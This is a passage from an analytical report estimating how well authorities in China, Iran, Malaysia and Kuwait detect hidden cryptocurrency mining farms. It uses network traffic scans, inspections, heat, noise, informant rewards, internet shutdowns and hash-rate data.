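The power per address is believable for small miners, but the last figure is far too high for bitcoin. New bitcoin machines in 2021 needed about 30 watts for each trillion hashes per second, and five-year-old models needed about 100. At those rates, 10.8 megawatts would have produced between 108 and 360 petahashes per second, 11 to 36 times as much as the regulator reported.

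Ether mining could explain the difference. Miners produced ether on graphics cards, and Ethereum's function was much slower to compute than bitcoin's, so a card needed about 2 watts for every million guesses per second. If the 10 petahashes came almost entirely from bitcoin machines, those machines would have used between 0.3 and 1 megawatt, leaving about 10 megawatts for graphics cards. The cards would then have used over 90% of the electricity but made only about 5 trillion guesses per second, or about 0.05% of the reported hash rate.

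The explanation fits other evidence about miners in China that autumn. The Shanghai list showed mostly Ether, and The Block described a growing number of small operations, some in people's homes, that mined on graphics cards. But the explanation also means that the combined hash rate is almost useless as a measure of size, because it adds together guesses at two very different functions. The electricity figure is also somewhat uncertain, because a communications regulator doesn't read electricity meters and may have estimated consumption from the number or type of connections.

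The traffic is harder to explain. Thirty kilobits per second is 30 to 100 times what Recabarren and Carbunar's figures imply for one machine, yet 2.4 kilowatts can power only one bitcoin machine or two or three sets of graphics cards. Traffic varies between currencies. In Shi and colleagues' recordings, bitcoin mining averaged about 16 packets of data per second, or roughly 13 kilobits assuming 100 bytes per packet. The six other currencies they mined deliberately, including three offshoots of Ethereum, averaged 0.2 to 1 packet per second. If most of Jiangsu's miners were producing Ether, their own messages would account for only a small part of the total. Huanqiu describes the figure as the outgoing traffic of mining pools, so it may include pool servers in Jiangsu that served miners elsewhere.

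The scan still found consumption too small to notice in electricity totals, about 0.01% of the province's demand in 2020 according to Fortune. A single 2.4-kilowatt farm would be well below the 5-kilowatt threshold for the example transformer in the previous section, even if it stole all its power.

### Zhejiang's inspections

Jiangsu's neighbour Zhejiang provides a better test, because inspectors there visited some of the flagged organisations and reported what they found. The province was looking for people who mined with the resources of government bodies, state companies and research institutions. CoinDesk's *China’s Zhejiang Busts GPU Mining Operation in Public Facilities* (2021) reports that officials screened 4,699 suspected IP addresses, picked out 184 belonging to 77 public bodies, and then visited 20 of those bodies.

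About 21% of Jiangsu's addresses, or 945, were in public institutions, compared with 4% in Zhejiang. The two provinces may have defined a public institution differently, or Zhejiang may have selected only its strongest cases. Either seems more likely than a fivefold difference in actual behaviour between neighbouring provinces.

The inspections found deliberate mining at 14 of 20 public bodies chosen at random, according to revised figures from China's anti-corruption commission. Forkast's *China’s Zhejiang province busts dozens of state-owned entities for mining crypto* reports that these 20 had 36 of the 183 addresses, which were spread across 78 public bodies. Forkast's earlier *China’s Zhejiang province busts covert crypto mining operations* had reported that the inspections confirmed mining at all 20 bodies, which it said had 119 of the addresses.

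Across the whole investigation, 34 bodies had mined deliberately, and at another 32, malware was mining on infected devices for somebody else. The traffic was real, but nearly half of the 66 bodies with a stated result were false alarms if the aim was to find illicit farms. Among the 20 chosen at random, six (30%) had not mined deliberately. With so few visits, the difference between that share and the overall one could easily be chance.

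The Guangdong guide helps explain the high proportion of infections, since it describes teaching and research servers as the machines most affected by mining malware. Under the guide, network managers should trace a suspected address and determine whether the mining is deliberate or caused by malware. Once they confirm mining, they should disconnect the computer. If somebody installed the software deliberately, the managers should also keep the equipment as evidence and refer the case to disciplinary officials.

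The farms were also small. Officials dealt with 68 mining machines, an average of two for each body that had mined deliberately, and punished 48 people. Inspectors with no list of addresses would have been unlikely to find two machines among the equipment on a university campus. According to CoinDesk, mining on graphics cards is harder to locate than bitcoin mining because it needs less power and no specialised equipment. However, using less power and ordinary equipment does not hide the connection to the mining pool.

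### Qihoo 360's national count

The best-known count for the whole of China comes from the Chinese cybersecurity company Qihoo 360. CoinDesk's *China’s Qihoo 360 Built Crypto Mining Monitoring Software to Support Crackdown* (2021) reports that the company detected an average of 109,000 active mining addresses a day in November 2021. Most were in Guangdong, Jiangsu, Zhejiang and Shandong, on home broadband, business lines and data-centre connections. Qihoo 360 had a product to promote, since it announced the figure along with a monitoring system for government agencies and firms.

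If "mostly" means more than half, those four provinces averaged at least 13,600 addresses each, about three times as many as either Jiangsu or Zhejiang had reported. Qihoo 360's count may be higher because it knew of more pools or included more infected computers. Some home connections also change their IP address, which can make one miner look like several. At Jiangsu's 2.4 kilowatts per address, the national total would be about 260 megawatts. The true figure could be far lower, because an infected office computer uses much less than 2.4 kilowatts.

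By then the pools were withdrawing from China. In October BTC.com announced that it would close its service on the mainland, and AntPool, then the second-largest bitcoin pool, said it would stop accepting connections from mainland IP addresses. The Block's *China's crypto censorship reaches over news outlets and mining pools* (2021) reports that in late November the domains of major pools became unreachable from ordinary Chinese addresses at almost the same time. CoinDesk attributes this to tampering with the system that turns domain names into IP addresses.

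Blocking pools makes mining harder but also makes the remaining miners harder to find. Miners who continue must connect through a foreign proxy or other intermediary, and the provider's logs then record that address instead of the pool's. The blocking began only in the last week of November, so Qihoo 360's average mostly covers the period before it.

### When the pool's address is unknown

A provider can instead try to recognise mining by the pattern of the messages. Shi and colleagues recorded encrypted mining traffic from seven currencies and found that over half the packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets. Their program checks ten packets at a time for characteristic sizes and timing. When a connection looks like mining, the program sends its own registration message to the server and checks whether the reply is like that of a mining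 pool.

About 99% of the traffic that the first stage flagged was mining (precision), and it flagged about 99% of all the mining traffic (recall). The test data contained roughly equal amounts of mining and ordinary traffic, so these scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of the ordinary traffic. At that rate, on a network where one connection in 1,000 is mining, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about ten to one.

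The second stage is therefore essential. Shi and colleagues got a recognisable answer from 147 of the 149 pool addresses they tried, and claim that the check reduces false positives from an industry average of about 30% to below 5%. However, they set up the private pools in that test themselves, using publicly available software. A cautious miner could configure a pool to reject unknown connections, and the program could not then confirm that it was a pool. The check also cannot distinguish a deliberate miner from an infected computer, since both connect to a real pool.

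### Heat

Almost all the electricity that a mining machine uses ends up as heat. The four premises in the Johor case averaged 59 kilowatts each, more than the output of two ordinary domestic boilers, in a country where nobody needs heating. The operator has to get rid of that heat, usually by blowing air through the building. Warming a cubic metre of air by one degree takes about 1,200 joules, so:

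airflow in cubic metres per second = heat in watts / (1,200 × temperature rise)

If the air leaves 15 degrees warmer than it entered, a 59-kilowatt farm needs 3.3 cubic metres of air per second, enough to replace the air in a 300-cubic-metre shop every minute and a half. The same calculation gives a plausible result for the Tianjin farm, where police seized 600 machines and eight large fans. If the farm drew 0.6 to 1.3 megawatts, each fan would have had to move 4 to 9 cubic metres per second, which is reasonable for a big industrial fan.

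If the operator sealed the Johor shop, the air inside would initially warm by about 10 degrees a minute, ignoring heat absorbed by the walls and machines. He can spread the exhaust over several openings or release it at the back, but he can't keep the heat inside for long.

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation from surfaces, so it can show a warm vent, fan housing or roof. It can't show what is behind a brick wall, and the hot air itself is almost invisible to it. A good handheld camera distinguishes temperatures less than a tenth of a degree apart. An officer across the street could therefore easily see that one shop's vent was much hotter than its neighbours', but someone would first have to send the officer to that street.

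A drone can cover more ground. If its camera is 640 pixels wide and has a 45-degree field of view, an image taken from a height of 100 metres is 83 metres wide and each pixel covers 13 centimetres. A vent half a metre across fills about 15 pixels. This is probably why Malaysian police found drones useful over rows of shops, where they could compare many similar roofs in one flight. Drones would work best at night, when the sun is no longer heating the roofs and most shops are closed. Bakeries, laundries and cold stores would still cause false alarms, so police can use a drone to choose which buildings to check within a suspected district, but not to see what is inside them.

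Satellite images show much less detail. Lagonsin (2026), *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas*, reports that the British company SatVu released a thermal image of a large bitcoin mining campus in Rockdale, Texas, with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu said the heat from rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards showed which parts of the campus were running and which were dormant. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and SatVu already knew where the mine was and what it did. The example supports using satellites to check whether a known site is active, a much easier task than finding a secret one.

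The same resolution would be poor for finding a Johor farm. Each pixel covers about 12 square metres, so a vent half a metre on each side and 20 degrees hotter than the roof around it would raise the pixel's average temperature by only 0.4 degrees. Roofs on the same street can differ by more than that because of their colour, material and insulation.

A building like those in Zhenjiang, with half a megawatt to one megawatt of machines, would be easier to see. If its roof covered 1,000 square metres, the machines would produce 500 to 1,000 watts of heat per square metre of roof, about as much as strong sunlight, and would do so all night. Even if most of that heat left in the air, the vents and fans should show up in a satellite image with 3.5-metre resolution. But so would the many factories in an industrial city that run hot at night, and an investigator would still need traffic or electricity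 records to decide which buildings to visit.

### Noise

The fans that remove the heat also make a lot of noise. A typical air-cooled mining machine produces about 75 decibels at one metre, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner. Identical machines add together as follows:

total decibels = decibels from one machine + 10 × log₁₀(number of machines)

The Johor farm had about 18 machines per building, which would bring the total noise to about 88 decibels. Ten metres from an open vent, the level might be 68 decibels, a little louder than normal conversation. A solid brick wall that blocked 40 decibels would reduce that to 28, quieter than most streets at night. Most of the sound that reaches the neighbours therefore comes through the openings needed for cooling. The operator could fit silencers or submerge the machines in cooling liquid, which removes most of the need for fans, but both cost money,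 and the heat would still have to leave the building.

Noise is a poor guide to a farm's size, because doubling the number of machines adds only 3 decibels, and a neighbour may not be able to tell 20 machines from 40. Constant noise from an apparently empty house is still suspicious, especially at night, and it is usually a neighbour who notices and complains. The Malaysian operators who played birdsong to cover the sound of their fans gave neighbours another reason to complain.

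A noise complaint can start a search in a place nobody had suspected. A microphone is unlikely to do this because police would have to put one on every street. Complaints depend on neighbours being close enough to be disturbed, so they should work best in terraced shops and houses, and badly on an industrial estate where ventilation fans run all the time.

### Informants

A neighbour who complains about noise may not know that the building contains mining machines, but an employee, electrician or landlord may know exactly what is inside, who owns it and how the operator gets the power. Investigators would otherwise need several kinds of sensor to get this information.

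Iran pays for this information, and the reward was about $725 in late 2024. Each machine at the Johor farm earned an estimated $280 to $350 or so a month, so the reward equals only two or three months' income from one machine. The operator of a 30-machine farm could pay a landlord or electrician considerably more to keep quiet. The reward is more likely to tempt somebody who gets nothing from the farm, such as a neighbour suffering from its noise or from power cuts.

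There seems to be no public count of how many Iranian farms the tips exposed, or how many tips did not lead to a farm. Without both figures, we can't tell whether the rewards helped find many farms that the electricity companies would have missed. A reward can also attract reports from people who have only heard a loud air conditioner or who have a grudge against a neighbour.

The risk of a tip-off should grow with the number of people who know about the farm. A larger farm generally needs more staff, deliveries and electrical work, so more people are likely to know about it. If each of ten people independently had a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 40%. With 30 people, it would be 79%. The 5% is only an illustration, and people who share in the profits or fear punishment may be much less likely to talk.

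One miner told The Block in 2021 that a good way to hide medium-sized operations in China was to make deals with factories that already used a lot of electricity. The miner said these deals depended heavily on trust and personal relationships, because somebody might report the operation.

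## What share of the hidden farms did the searches find?

Calculating a detection rate requires an estimate of how much mining the searches missed. Iran's power company has published several estimates. For China, analysts infer the amount from the apparent location of the bitcoin network's hash rate. More direct evidence comes from Iran, Russia and Kuwait, where mining stopped suddenly and engineers could see how far electricity use fell.

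### Iran's estimates

In March 2025 Tavanir, Iran's state electricity company, said it had seized over 240,000 mining machines in three years. Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown* reports that those machines had used about 800 megawatts. Tavanir estimated that another 700,000 illegal machines were still running and using about 2,000 megawatts. The seized machines therefore made up 26% of the combined number of machines and 29% of their combined power use.

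This figure compares several years of seizures with the machines running at one moment, so it is not quite a detection rate. An owner who lost ten machines in 2022 and replaced them would add ten to both the seizure count and the count of running machines.

Tavanir's estimates of what it had missed also vary a lot. In February 2025 its chief executive warned that illegal mining might use up to 3,000 megawatts, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran seizes 240,000 illegal crypto miners as power theft concerns mount* (2025). Abshenas's *ماینرهای غیرمجاز در ایران معادل 3 نیروگاه اتمی برق مصرف میکنند* (2026) quotes Hadi Sefidmou, who runs Tavanir's oversight of mining, as saying in January 2026 that mining used 1,400 megawatts, as much as the peak demand of four provinces. Later in 2026 the newspaper Javan's *استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز معادل مصرف برق ۴ استان* also compared mining with four provinces,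 but put the load at 3,750 megawatts.

The officials did not explain how they reached any of these figures. They may have based them on electricity demand at night. Kayhan's *بازگشت برق ۲۲۰ هزار خانوار به شبکه با کشف ۲۲ هزار ماینر* reports that electricity use between 1 and 6 a.m. had grown by more than 10%, and links much of the growth to hidden mining. But air conditioners, refrigerators and many factories also run at night, so the growth sets only a loose upper limit on mining.

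### The yearly chance of being found

If a search seizes a steady share of the running machines each year, we can estimate how long a machine is likely to survive:

yearly chance = machines seized in a year / machines running

share still running after t days = (1 − yearly chance)^(t/365)

Taken literally, Tavanir's March 2025 figures mean 80,000 seizures a year among 700,000 machines. At that rate, a running machine would have had an 11% chance of being seized within a year, and about 97% of machines would have gone 100 days without being seized.

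However, the "three years" is almost certainly a mistake. Forkast's *Iran closes down more unauthorized crypto mining farms* reports that Tavanir had seized 216,758 pieces of hardware from 5,380 farms by 2021. If it had then seized another 240,000, the total would have passed 450,000 by 2025. But in mid-2026 Sefidmou gave the total since 2019 as just over 290,000, according to Kayhan's *«استخراج غیرمجاز رمزارز» عامل ۳۰ درصد از ناترازی برق کشور*. The 240,000 must be a running total since 2019. Javan seems to make a similar mistake when it reports 267,000 seizures in a single Iranian year, since the running total would have been about that by the end of the year.

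Tavanir's annual figures are much lower. Sefidmou told Kayhan that Tavanir seized 19,500 machines in the year to March 2025, and over 22,000 in roughly the next ten months. Mohammad Allahdad, then a deputy head of Tavanir, gave a figure of 30,000 for one recent year in Mehr News Agency's *مصرف ماینرها معادل ۴ برابر صادرات برق ایران است*. At about 25,000 seizures a year, a machine's yearly chance of being seized falls to 3.6%, and 99% of machines would go 100 days without being seized. Seizing half of them would take 19 years, and they would stop being worth the electricity long before then.

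Even these figures aren't fully consistent. The running total of seizures rose by only about 23,000 between 2021 and early 2025, and 19,500 of those came in the final year. That leaves fewer than 4,000 for the preceding two and a half years, which seems too few for a country that was searching throughout. The 2021 count may have included equipment other than mining machines.

The calculation assumes a constant chance of discovery, but Iran's experience suggests that it fell. In the early years, Sefidmou said, miners ran their machines on metered power, and inspectors visited as soon as a customer's use rose. Miners then turned to stealing power. When power disappears from the supply to a housing complex, inspectors may have to get a court order and check every home. This would help explain why Tavanir seized some 217,000 items in its first two years or so, but only 20,000 to 30,000 machines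 a year recently.

The calculation also assumes a fixed group of 700,000 machines, with no replacements or newcomers. If newcomers are easier to catch, as Shakoor's account of first-time miners suggests, experienced operators face less risk than the average. The calculation doesn't account for farm size either. If half of the machines were in large farms with a 6% yearly chance of discovery, the other half would need a chance of only 1.2% to produce the same average.

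Seizure counts also leave out farms whose owners removed the machines before inspectors got in. Sefidmou said a delay of three to five minutes in entering a building could give the owner enough time to do this. The chance of locating a farm must therefore be somewhat higher than the chance of seizing its machines, though nobody has published how often inspectors found the machines gone.

### When the internet went down

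An internet shutdown makes it possible to measure mining without finding any farms. A machine that loses its connection to its mining pool stops mining and uses little power. If the whole country goes offline, the fall in electricity use should include the power used by every farm that depends on the public internet, whether or not the authorities know about it.

Iran restricted its internet in June 2025, during the war with Israel. According to the Internet Society, traffic fell to about a quarter of normal on 13 June and to nearly 3% on 18 June. It returned to a quarter on 21 June, and full service appeared to resume on 25 June. Iran International's *Crypto mining accounts for up to 20% of Iran's power shortage* (2025) reports that national electricity use dropped by 2,400 megawatts during the outage. Tavanir attributed the drop to over 900,000 illegal mining machines shutting down.

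Nobody counted those 900,000 machines. Tavanir probably calculated the number from the 2,400-megawatt drop, since dividing the drop by 900,000 gives 2.7 kilowatts each, which is within the range that Sefidmou gives for a typical machine. The drop itself is the useful evidence, but 2,400 megawatts may be a maximum, because Energy Press quotes Allahdad as describing a reduction of "up to" that amount on the days when the internet was down.

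The main difficulty is separating the effect of mining from that of the war, which closed shops, offices and factories and led many people to leave Tehran. People who moved to another province would have taken most of their household consumption with them, but closed factories stopped using power. The whole drop was only 3.4% of that summer's record demand, which was just above 70,000 megawatts. If wartime closures reduced all other electricity use by 2%, they would account for about 1,400 megawatts of the drop and leave 1,000 for mining. A 3.5% reduction would account for the entire drop.

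The figure could also be too low, because a farm with a satellite link or private connection could have kept running. The drop includes licensed farms too, though Sefidmou describes their consumption as very limited.

Hourly data could help separate mining from the effects of war. Mining farms draw constant power, so shutting them down should have cut demand by the same amount at night as during the day, whereas closing offices mostly cuts daytime demand. Demand from mining should also have fallen sharply when the internet connection failed on 18 June, several days after the fighting began. Tavanir must have hourly readings, but doesn't seem to have published them.

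Iran's two shutdowns in 2026 lasted longer. According to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2026), the first began on the evening of 8 January, and traffic started to recover on 27 January. The second began shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. SBS News' *'An old move'* (2026) reports that connectivity then stayed at about 1% of its pre-war level, in what became the longest nationwide outage on record.

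There seems to be no official figure for how much electricity use fell during either shutdown. Sözcü's *Santraller vurulunca İran 50 milyar TL kar eden gizli para makinesinin tuşuna*, a Turkish newspaper article, claims that closing Iran's mines during the war freed about 1,000 megawatts. This is weak evidence, because the article divides the 1,000 megawatts among 700,000 machines, which gives each about half the power in Tavanir's estimate, and it puts the average cost of mining a bitcoin at more than 2,000 times the coin's price.

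The Russian power company Rosseti has run a much cleaner version of this test in Dagestan, a region in the North Caucasus. Its engineers arranged for internet providers to cut the connection briefly while they watched the electricity load. Digital Watch's *Russian power firms find new way to spot illegal crypto miners* reports that the load fell by 3.2 megawatts, which the company took to mean about 900 mining machines, at 3.6 kilowatts each, in an area with fewer than 900 families. Because the cut was short and local, little else had time to change. If inspectors then searched the area, they could divide the power of the machines they found by 3.2 megawatts to get a real detection rate.

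### What the hash rate suggests about Iran

The bitcoin network offers another check on the Iranian figures, though a crude one. If 900,000 machines went offline together, the global hash rate should have fallen. Allahdad said reports put the June 2025 fall at 5% to 12%, and he thought 12% was very high.

These percentages are less informative than they seem. Nobody measures the global hash rate directly, so analysts usually infer it from how quickly miners find blocks. Miners are expected to find 144 blocks a day, but the actual number varies by about 12, or 8%, purely by chance. Over a week, the random variation is still about 3%. American mines also often cut back in summer, for the reasons Majumder and colleagues describe, so even a real fall may not have come entirely from Iran.

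Estimates by country are even harder to reconcile with Tavanir's claims. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) estimates Iran's mining at only 7 exahashes per second in mid-2025, or 7 million trillion guesses per second. The estimate comes from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells software and other services to miners. If Iran's machines had used 2,400 megawatts to mine at that rate, they would have needed 343 watts for each trillion guesses per second. Even models from about 2016 needed only about 100 watts.

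Philpot's estimate for Iran rose to about 9 exahashes before the strikes of February 2026, then fell to 2. He attributes the fall to the damaged grid and emergency power cuts, but the internet blackout began at almost the same time and would have stopped many of the same machines. At the previous section's figures of 30 to 100 watts per trillion guesses a second, the loss of 7 exahashes corresponds to between 210 and 700 megawatts. In mid-2026 Sefidmou still put illegal mining at over 2,000 megawatts. If those machines produced only 2 exahashes, they would have needed over 1,000 watts per trillion guesses a second, which is implausibly high at more than ten times the upper figure.

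Hashrate Index could easily be missing Iranian miners, who have good reason to hide their location from foreign pools because of sanctions. Some machines may also mine other currencies. MEXC cites a much higher 4.2% of the global hash rate, which would be about 38 exahashes in mid-2025 and would fit Tavanir's 2,000 megawatts. But the origin of that figure is unclear, and it may be out of date, since it is close to the 4.64% that the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, gave for April 2021.

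The choice of estimate changes the yearly chance of discovery more than tenfold. The table assumes 25,000 seizures a year throughout.

| Illegal machines running | Basis | Yearly chance of seizure | Still running after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | Philpot's 9 exahashes, at 100 trillion guesses per second per machine | 28% | 91% |
| 406,000 | 95% of the 427,000 machines reported by MEXC | 6.2% | 98% |
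| 700,000 | Tavanir, March 2025, from Iran International | 3.6% | 99% |
| 900,000 | Tavanir's reading of the June 2025 shutdown, from Iran International | 2.8% | 99% |
| 1,140,000 | Javan's 3,750 megawatts, at 3.3 kilowatts per machine | 2.2% | 99% |

The first row probably overstates how well the search worked, because it assumes fairly modern machines and an accurate hash-rate map. Even at that rate, nine in ten machines would go unfound for 100 days. The Iranian evidence is too poor to establish a yearly rate, but under any of these estimates a short-lived operation would have had a good chance of escaping detection.

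### China after the ban

China's ban appeared at first to have worked almost completely. *U.S. leapfrogs China to become the world's #1 Bitcoin miner* (Mathis, 2021) reported in October that the crackdown had "effectively eliminated" mining there. The evidence was Cambridge data that put China's share of bitcoin's hash rate at zero in July.

Seven months later, Cambridge released new figures. South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that China accounted for about a fifth of the world's hash rate from September 2021 to January 2022. So miners in China were already producing about that share when Mathis's article appeared.

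Cambridge estimates miners' locations from mining pools' data on where their users connect from. A miner in Sichuan who connects through a proxy server in another country appears to be in that country. Chinese miners are very unlikely to have dismantled everything by July and rebuilt a fifth of the world's capacity by September. Many of them probably hid behind foreign proxies until they thought it was safe to stop.

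Electricity records show that a large part of the decline was real. In *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*, George, Han and Salvo (2026) compared electricity consumption in China's four main mining provinces with consumption in the other provinces, before and after the ban. This method, called difference-in-differences, uses the other provinces to estimate what would have happened without the ban. Consumption in the four provinces fell by a total of 4,679 gigawatt-hours a month, an average of about 6.4 gigawatts. China also exported more mining equipment, much of it to the United States, which indicates that many machines were moved abroad rather than hidden.

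But this can't confirm that mining fell to zero. The network ran at roughly 170 exahashes per second in the spring of 2021, and about half of that was in China. Depending on the age of the machines, that half would have used between 2.6 and 8.5 gigawatts. A fall of 6.4 gigawatts could mean that nearly all mining stopped, or that a quarter of it continued.

The revised figures also allow a rough test of the traffic scans in the previous section. A fifth of the network in late 2021 was about 32 exahashes per second, which would have used between 1 and 3.2 gigawatts. If the 109,000 addresses Qihoo 360 found matched Jiangsu's average power per address, they used about 260 megawatts, or between 8% and 27% of that total. The true share may have been higher, because a large farm can sit behind one address, or lower, because many of the addresses belonged to infected computers.

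Four years after the ban, China was still the world's third-largest bitcoin miner. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) puts its share in October 2025 at 14.1%, or about 145 exahashes. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) explains that the estimates combine pool data with sales of mining machines and adoption of firmware, the software that controls the machines. A proxy distorts only the pool data, so it should distort these estimates less than Cambridge's. But brokers can resell machines across borders, and weighting the three sources takes judgement.

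Inspectors also can't use the data to decide where to search, because there is no public breakdown by region, according to TheMinerMag's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025). People in the machine trade repeatedly mentioned Xinjiang, which covers about a sixth of China's land area. Anonymous posts also claimed that police there had seized hundreds of thousands of machines, but nobody has verified this claim.

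How much power 145 exahashes would take depends on how efficient the machines are. *China BTC miners shut down roughly 1.3 GW in Xinjiang* (Harper, 2025) gives an industry estimate that 100 exahashes of mining in Xinjiang came from up to 500,000 machines and used 2 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, China's hidden mines would have used 2.9 gigawatts. If they mostly ran the Antminer S19, an older model that needs about 34 watts per trillion guesses per second, the total would be nearly 5 gigawatts.

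Harper's own lower estimate, 1.3 to 1.63 gigawatts for the same 100 exahashes, rests on inconsistent assumptions. It assumes that each of 400,000 to 500,000 machines draws as much power as an S19, but each would have to make at least 200 trillion guesses per second, about twice what an S19 can do.

### The Xinjiang closures

In December 2025, an inspection campaign in Xinjiang seemed to close most of China's hidden mining within days. Jack Jianping Kong, who runs the chipmaker Nano Labs, wrote that the global hash rate had fallen by 100 exahashes in a day and that at least 400,000 machines had shut down in China. If his figures had been correct and the shutdowns permanent, the authorities would have removed 69% of the country's hidden hash rate.

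Most of the lost hash rate came back within the week. TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Network Shrugs off China Crackdown* (2025) examined the hash rates that individual pools reported. These are more reliable over short periods than estimates from block times, because miners send shares to their pools much more often than blocks are found. The largest losses were at two pools that mainly serve North America, where mines were cutting back during a cold snap. Pools with Chinese origins lost about 100 exahashes together, but they also have customers in other countries. By 17 December the major pools' combined hash rate was only about 20 exahashes below its earlier level. A day later, SpiderPool was the only large pool that had not recovered, and it was down by about the same amount.

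Hashrate Index later reached a similar figure. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) for the first quarter lowers its estimate for China from 145 exahashes to 125, although it repeats the claim about 400,000 machines. A lasting loss of 20 exahashes would be 14% of China's hidden hash rate, or about 400 megawatts at Harper's industry rate. By the third quarter the estimate had fallen to 115, but low bitcoin prices were closing mines worldwide by then, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the searches.

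Even the 14% figure measures closures rather than discoveries. Harper's sources said that the investigation began after operators had advertised their sites on social media, and that many miners then switched off voluntarily. The authorities hardly needed to search for the advertised sites. TheEnergyMag also suggests that some miners may have shut down for a few days and then quietly restarted, in which case an inspector could have visited a farm while it was switched off.

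The bitcoin figures also leave out other currencies. Litecoin's hash rate fell by about a fifth at the same time and had not recovered when TheEnergyMag published its analysis. A campaign could therefore close many farms that estimates of China's bitcoin mining don't include.

### Malaysia and Kuwait

Malaysia publishes no estimate of the farms it has missed. The annual figure in the headline of New Straits Times' *Illegal Bitcoin miners steal RM700m in power annually* (2026) includes only power stolen by farms the utility had already found.

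Philpot's map provides a rough alternative. It gives Malaysia about 6 exahashes per second in 2026, which would take 60,000 machines at 100 trillion guesses per second each, or 200,000 older ones at 30 trillion. The authorities have seized about 17,000 machines a year since 2022, which is 9% to 29% of those totals. The totals include legal mines, so the rate for illegal machines could be higher. But if Malaysian miners often use foreign proxies, the map missed some of them and the true rate is lower.

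The best evidence that a search found most of the hidden farms comes from Kuwait, but it covers only one area. In April 2025 officials raided homes in Wafra, in the far south, where the electricity ministry had said about 100 homes were mining. The ministry then reported that the load at the area's main transformer stations had fallen from 85 megawatts to 36, according to The Times Kuwait's *Govt vows zero tolerance, power consumption in Wafra plummets amid crypto raids*. Arab Times' *Kuwait saves 15M dinars in energy costs with crypto mining crackdown* (2025) adds that the load fell while temperatures were rising, when air conditioning would normally increase demand.

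If the whole drop was mining, the campaign stopped 49 megawatts of it. Some of the remaining 36 megawatts could also have been mining. If all of it was, the campaign stopped 58% of the total. But the other homes must have used some of the 36 megawatts, so the true share was higher. If only 10 of the 36 were mining, for example, the share would have been 83%.

However, 49 megawatts is surprisingly large for 100 homes, since it comes to 490 kilowatts each, or about 150 machines. Reuters' *Kuwait cracks down on cryptocurrency mining amid power crisis* (2025) reports that some of the homes used up to 20 times the normal amount of electricity. Even if every home did so, a normal home would have to use about 25 kilowatts for the average to reach 490, which seems far too high for April. Wafra probably had many more mining homes than the ministry knew about, and their owners switched off their machines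 when they heard about the raids.

The size of the drop also casts doubt on the hash-rate maps. Cambridge estimated Kuwait's share of bitcoin mining at 0.05% in 2022. At the network's 2025 size, that share would have used 14 to 45 megawatts, less than the raids seem to have stopped in Wafra alone. Kuwait's share may have grown since 2022, or the maps may have left out most of its miners from the start.

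Wafra was also an easy place to search. The ministry already suspected it, and mining used so much of the area's power that the transformer readings could hardly have looked normal. The readings also can't show where the machines went afterwards. Wafra's load would have fallen by the same amount whether the police seized an owner's machines or he moved them to a house in another district.

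## How small were the farms that were found, and how large?

Most of the illicit farms that authorities have reported were small. The average farm found in Iran or Malaysia had between about a dozen and 50 machines, enough to fill a room or a small shop. A few farms were hundreds of times larger, and some of those had run for a year or more.

### The average farm

The farms Iran found early on were fairly large. The 1,620 farms that Tavanir had closed by January 2021 used 250 megawatts, according to Voell. That is an average of 154 kilowatts per farm, enough for 47 machines at 3.3 kilowatts each. The later count in Forkast, 216,758 pieces of hardware from 5,380 farms, averages 40 pieces per farm, or 133 kilowatts if each also draws 3.3 kilowatts.

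The second average may be too high. Tavanir said those farms used as much electricity as 800,000 households. In WANA's *Iran ranks fourth in global cryptocurrency mining*, the head of Tehran province's electricity company equates 3,359 kilowatts with 10,000 homes. At that rate, 800,000 households would use 269 megawatts, or only 50 kilowatts per farm. Either the two companies assumed different levels of household electricity use, or many of the seized items weren't mining machines.

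Farms found later in 2021 were smaller. *Iran Continues Crackdown on Illegal Crypto Mining, Seizes Hundreds of Mining Rigs* reports that Tavanir took 227 machines from 14 homes in one week, about 16 per home. It also gives new national totals of 5,756 farms and 221,390 devices. Subtracting Forkast's earlier totals leaves 376 newly found farms with 4,632 devices, about 12 each. Inspectors may have found the biggest farms first, or started searching more homes. Even these homes were unlike ordinary customers, since 16 machines draw about 53 kilowatts, ten times the peak of the example home in the section on electricity records.

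Tehran province's own tally is similar, with 104 farms and 1,465 machines, or an average of 14 machines and 32 kilowatts per farm. Fortune (2021) reported that Iran's 50 licensed mining centres together used 209 megawatts, or about 4.2 megawatts each. The average licensed centre used 27 times as much power as the average illicit farm closed by January 2021.

For Malaysia, the size has to come from money, namely the average loss per site, which is about 330,500 ringgit on the figures in Daily Express' *Illegal crypto mining costs TNB RM4.57b* (2025). A price of 0.45 ringgit per kilowatt-hour is an assumption, though it is close to the price implied by the Johor case. It gives:

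- energy per site: 330,500 / 0.45 = 734,000 kilowatt-hours
- average power if the farm ran for one year: 734,000 / 8,760 = 84 kilowatts
- average power if it ran for two years: 734,000 / 17,520 = 42 kilowatts

A raid in the state of Terengganu provides a check that doesn't require an electricity price. The Vibes' *Bitcoin mining operation busted in Terengganu over illegal power theft* (2025) reports that 45 machines cost the utility 36,000 ringgit a month, or 800 ringgit per machine. At that rate, a loss of 330,500 ringgit corresponds to 34 machines running for a year or 17 running for two. The actual average of 25 machines per raid would take about 16 months to cause that loss.

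That agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show how long a typical farm ran, because the loss figures already depend on the utility's guesses about duration.

### The Tehran factory

One find in Tehran shows how much a single farm can distort an average. In June 2021 police seized 7,000 machines from an abandoned factory in the west of the city, Iran's largest haul until then, according to The Algemeiner's *Iran Seizes 7,000 Cryptocurrency Computer Miners, Largest Haul to Date*. Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000* gives the Tehran electricity company's total for five months as just over 9,400 machines, so about three-quarters came from the factory. If the other 2,400 were in 150 farms of 16 machines each, the average over all 151 sites would be 62 machines, nearly four times the size of each of the smaller farms.

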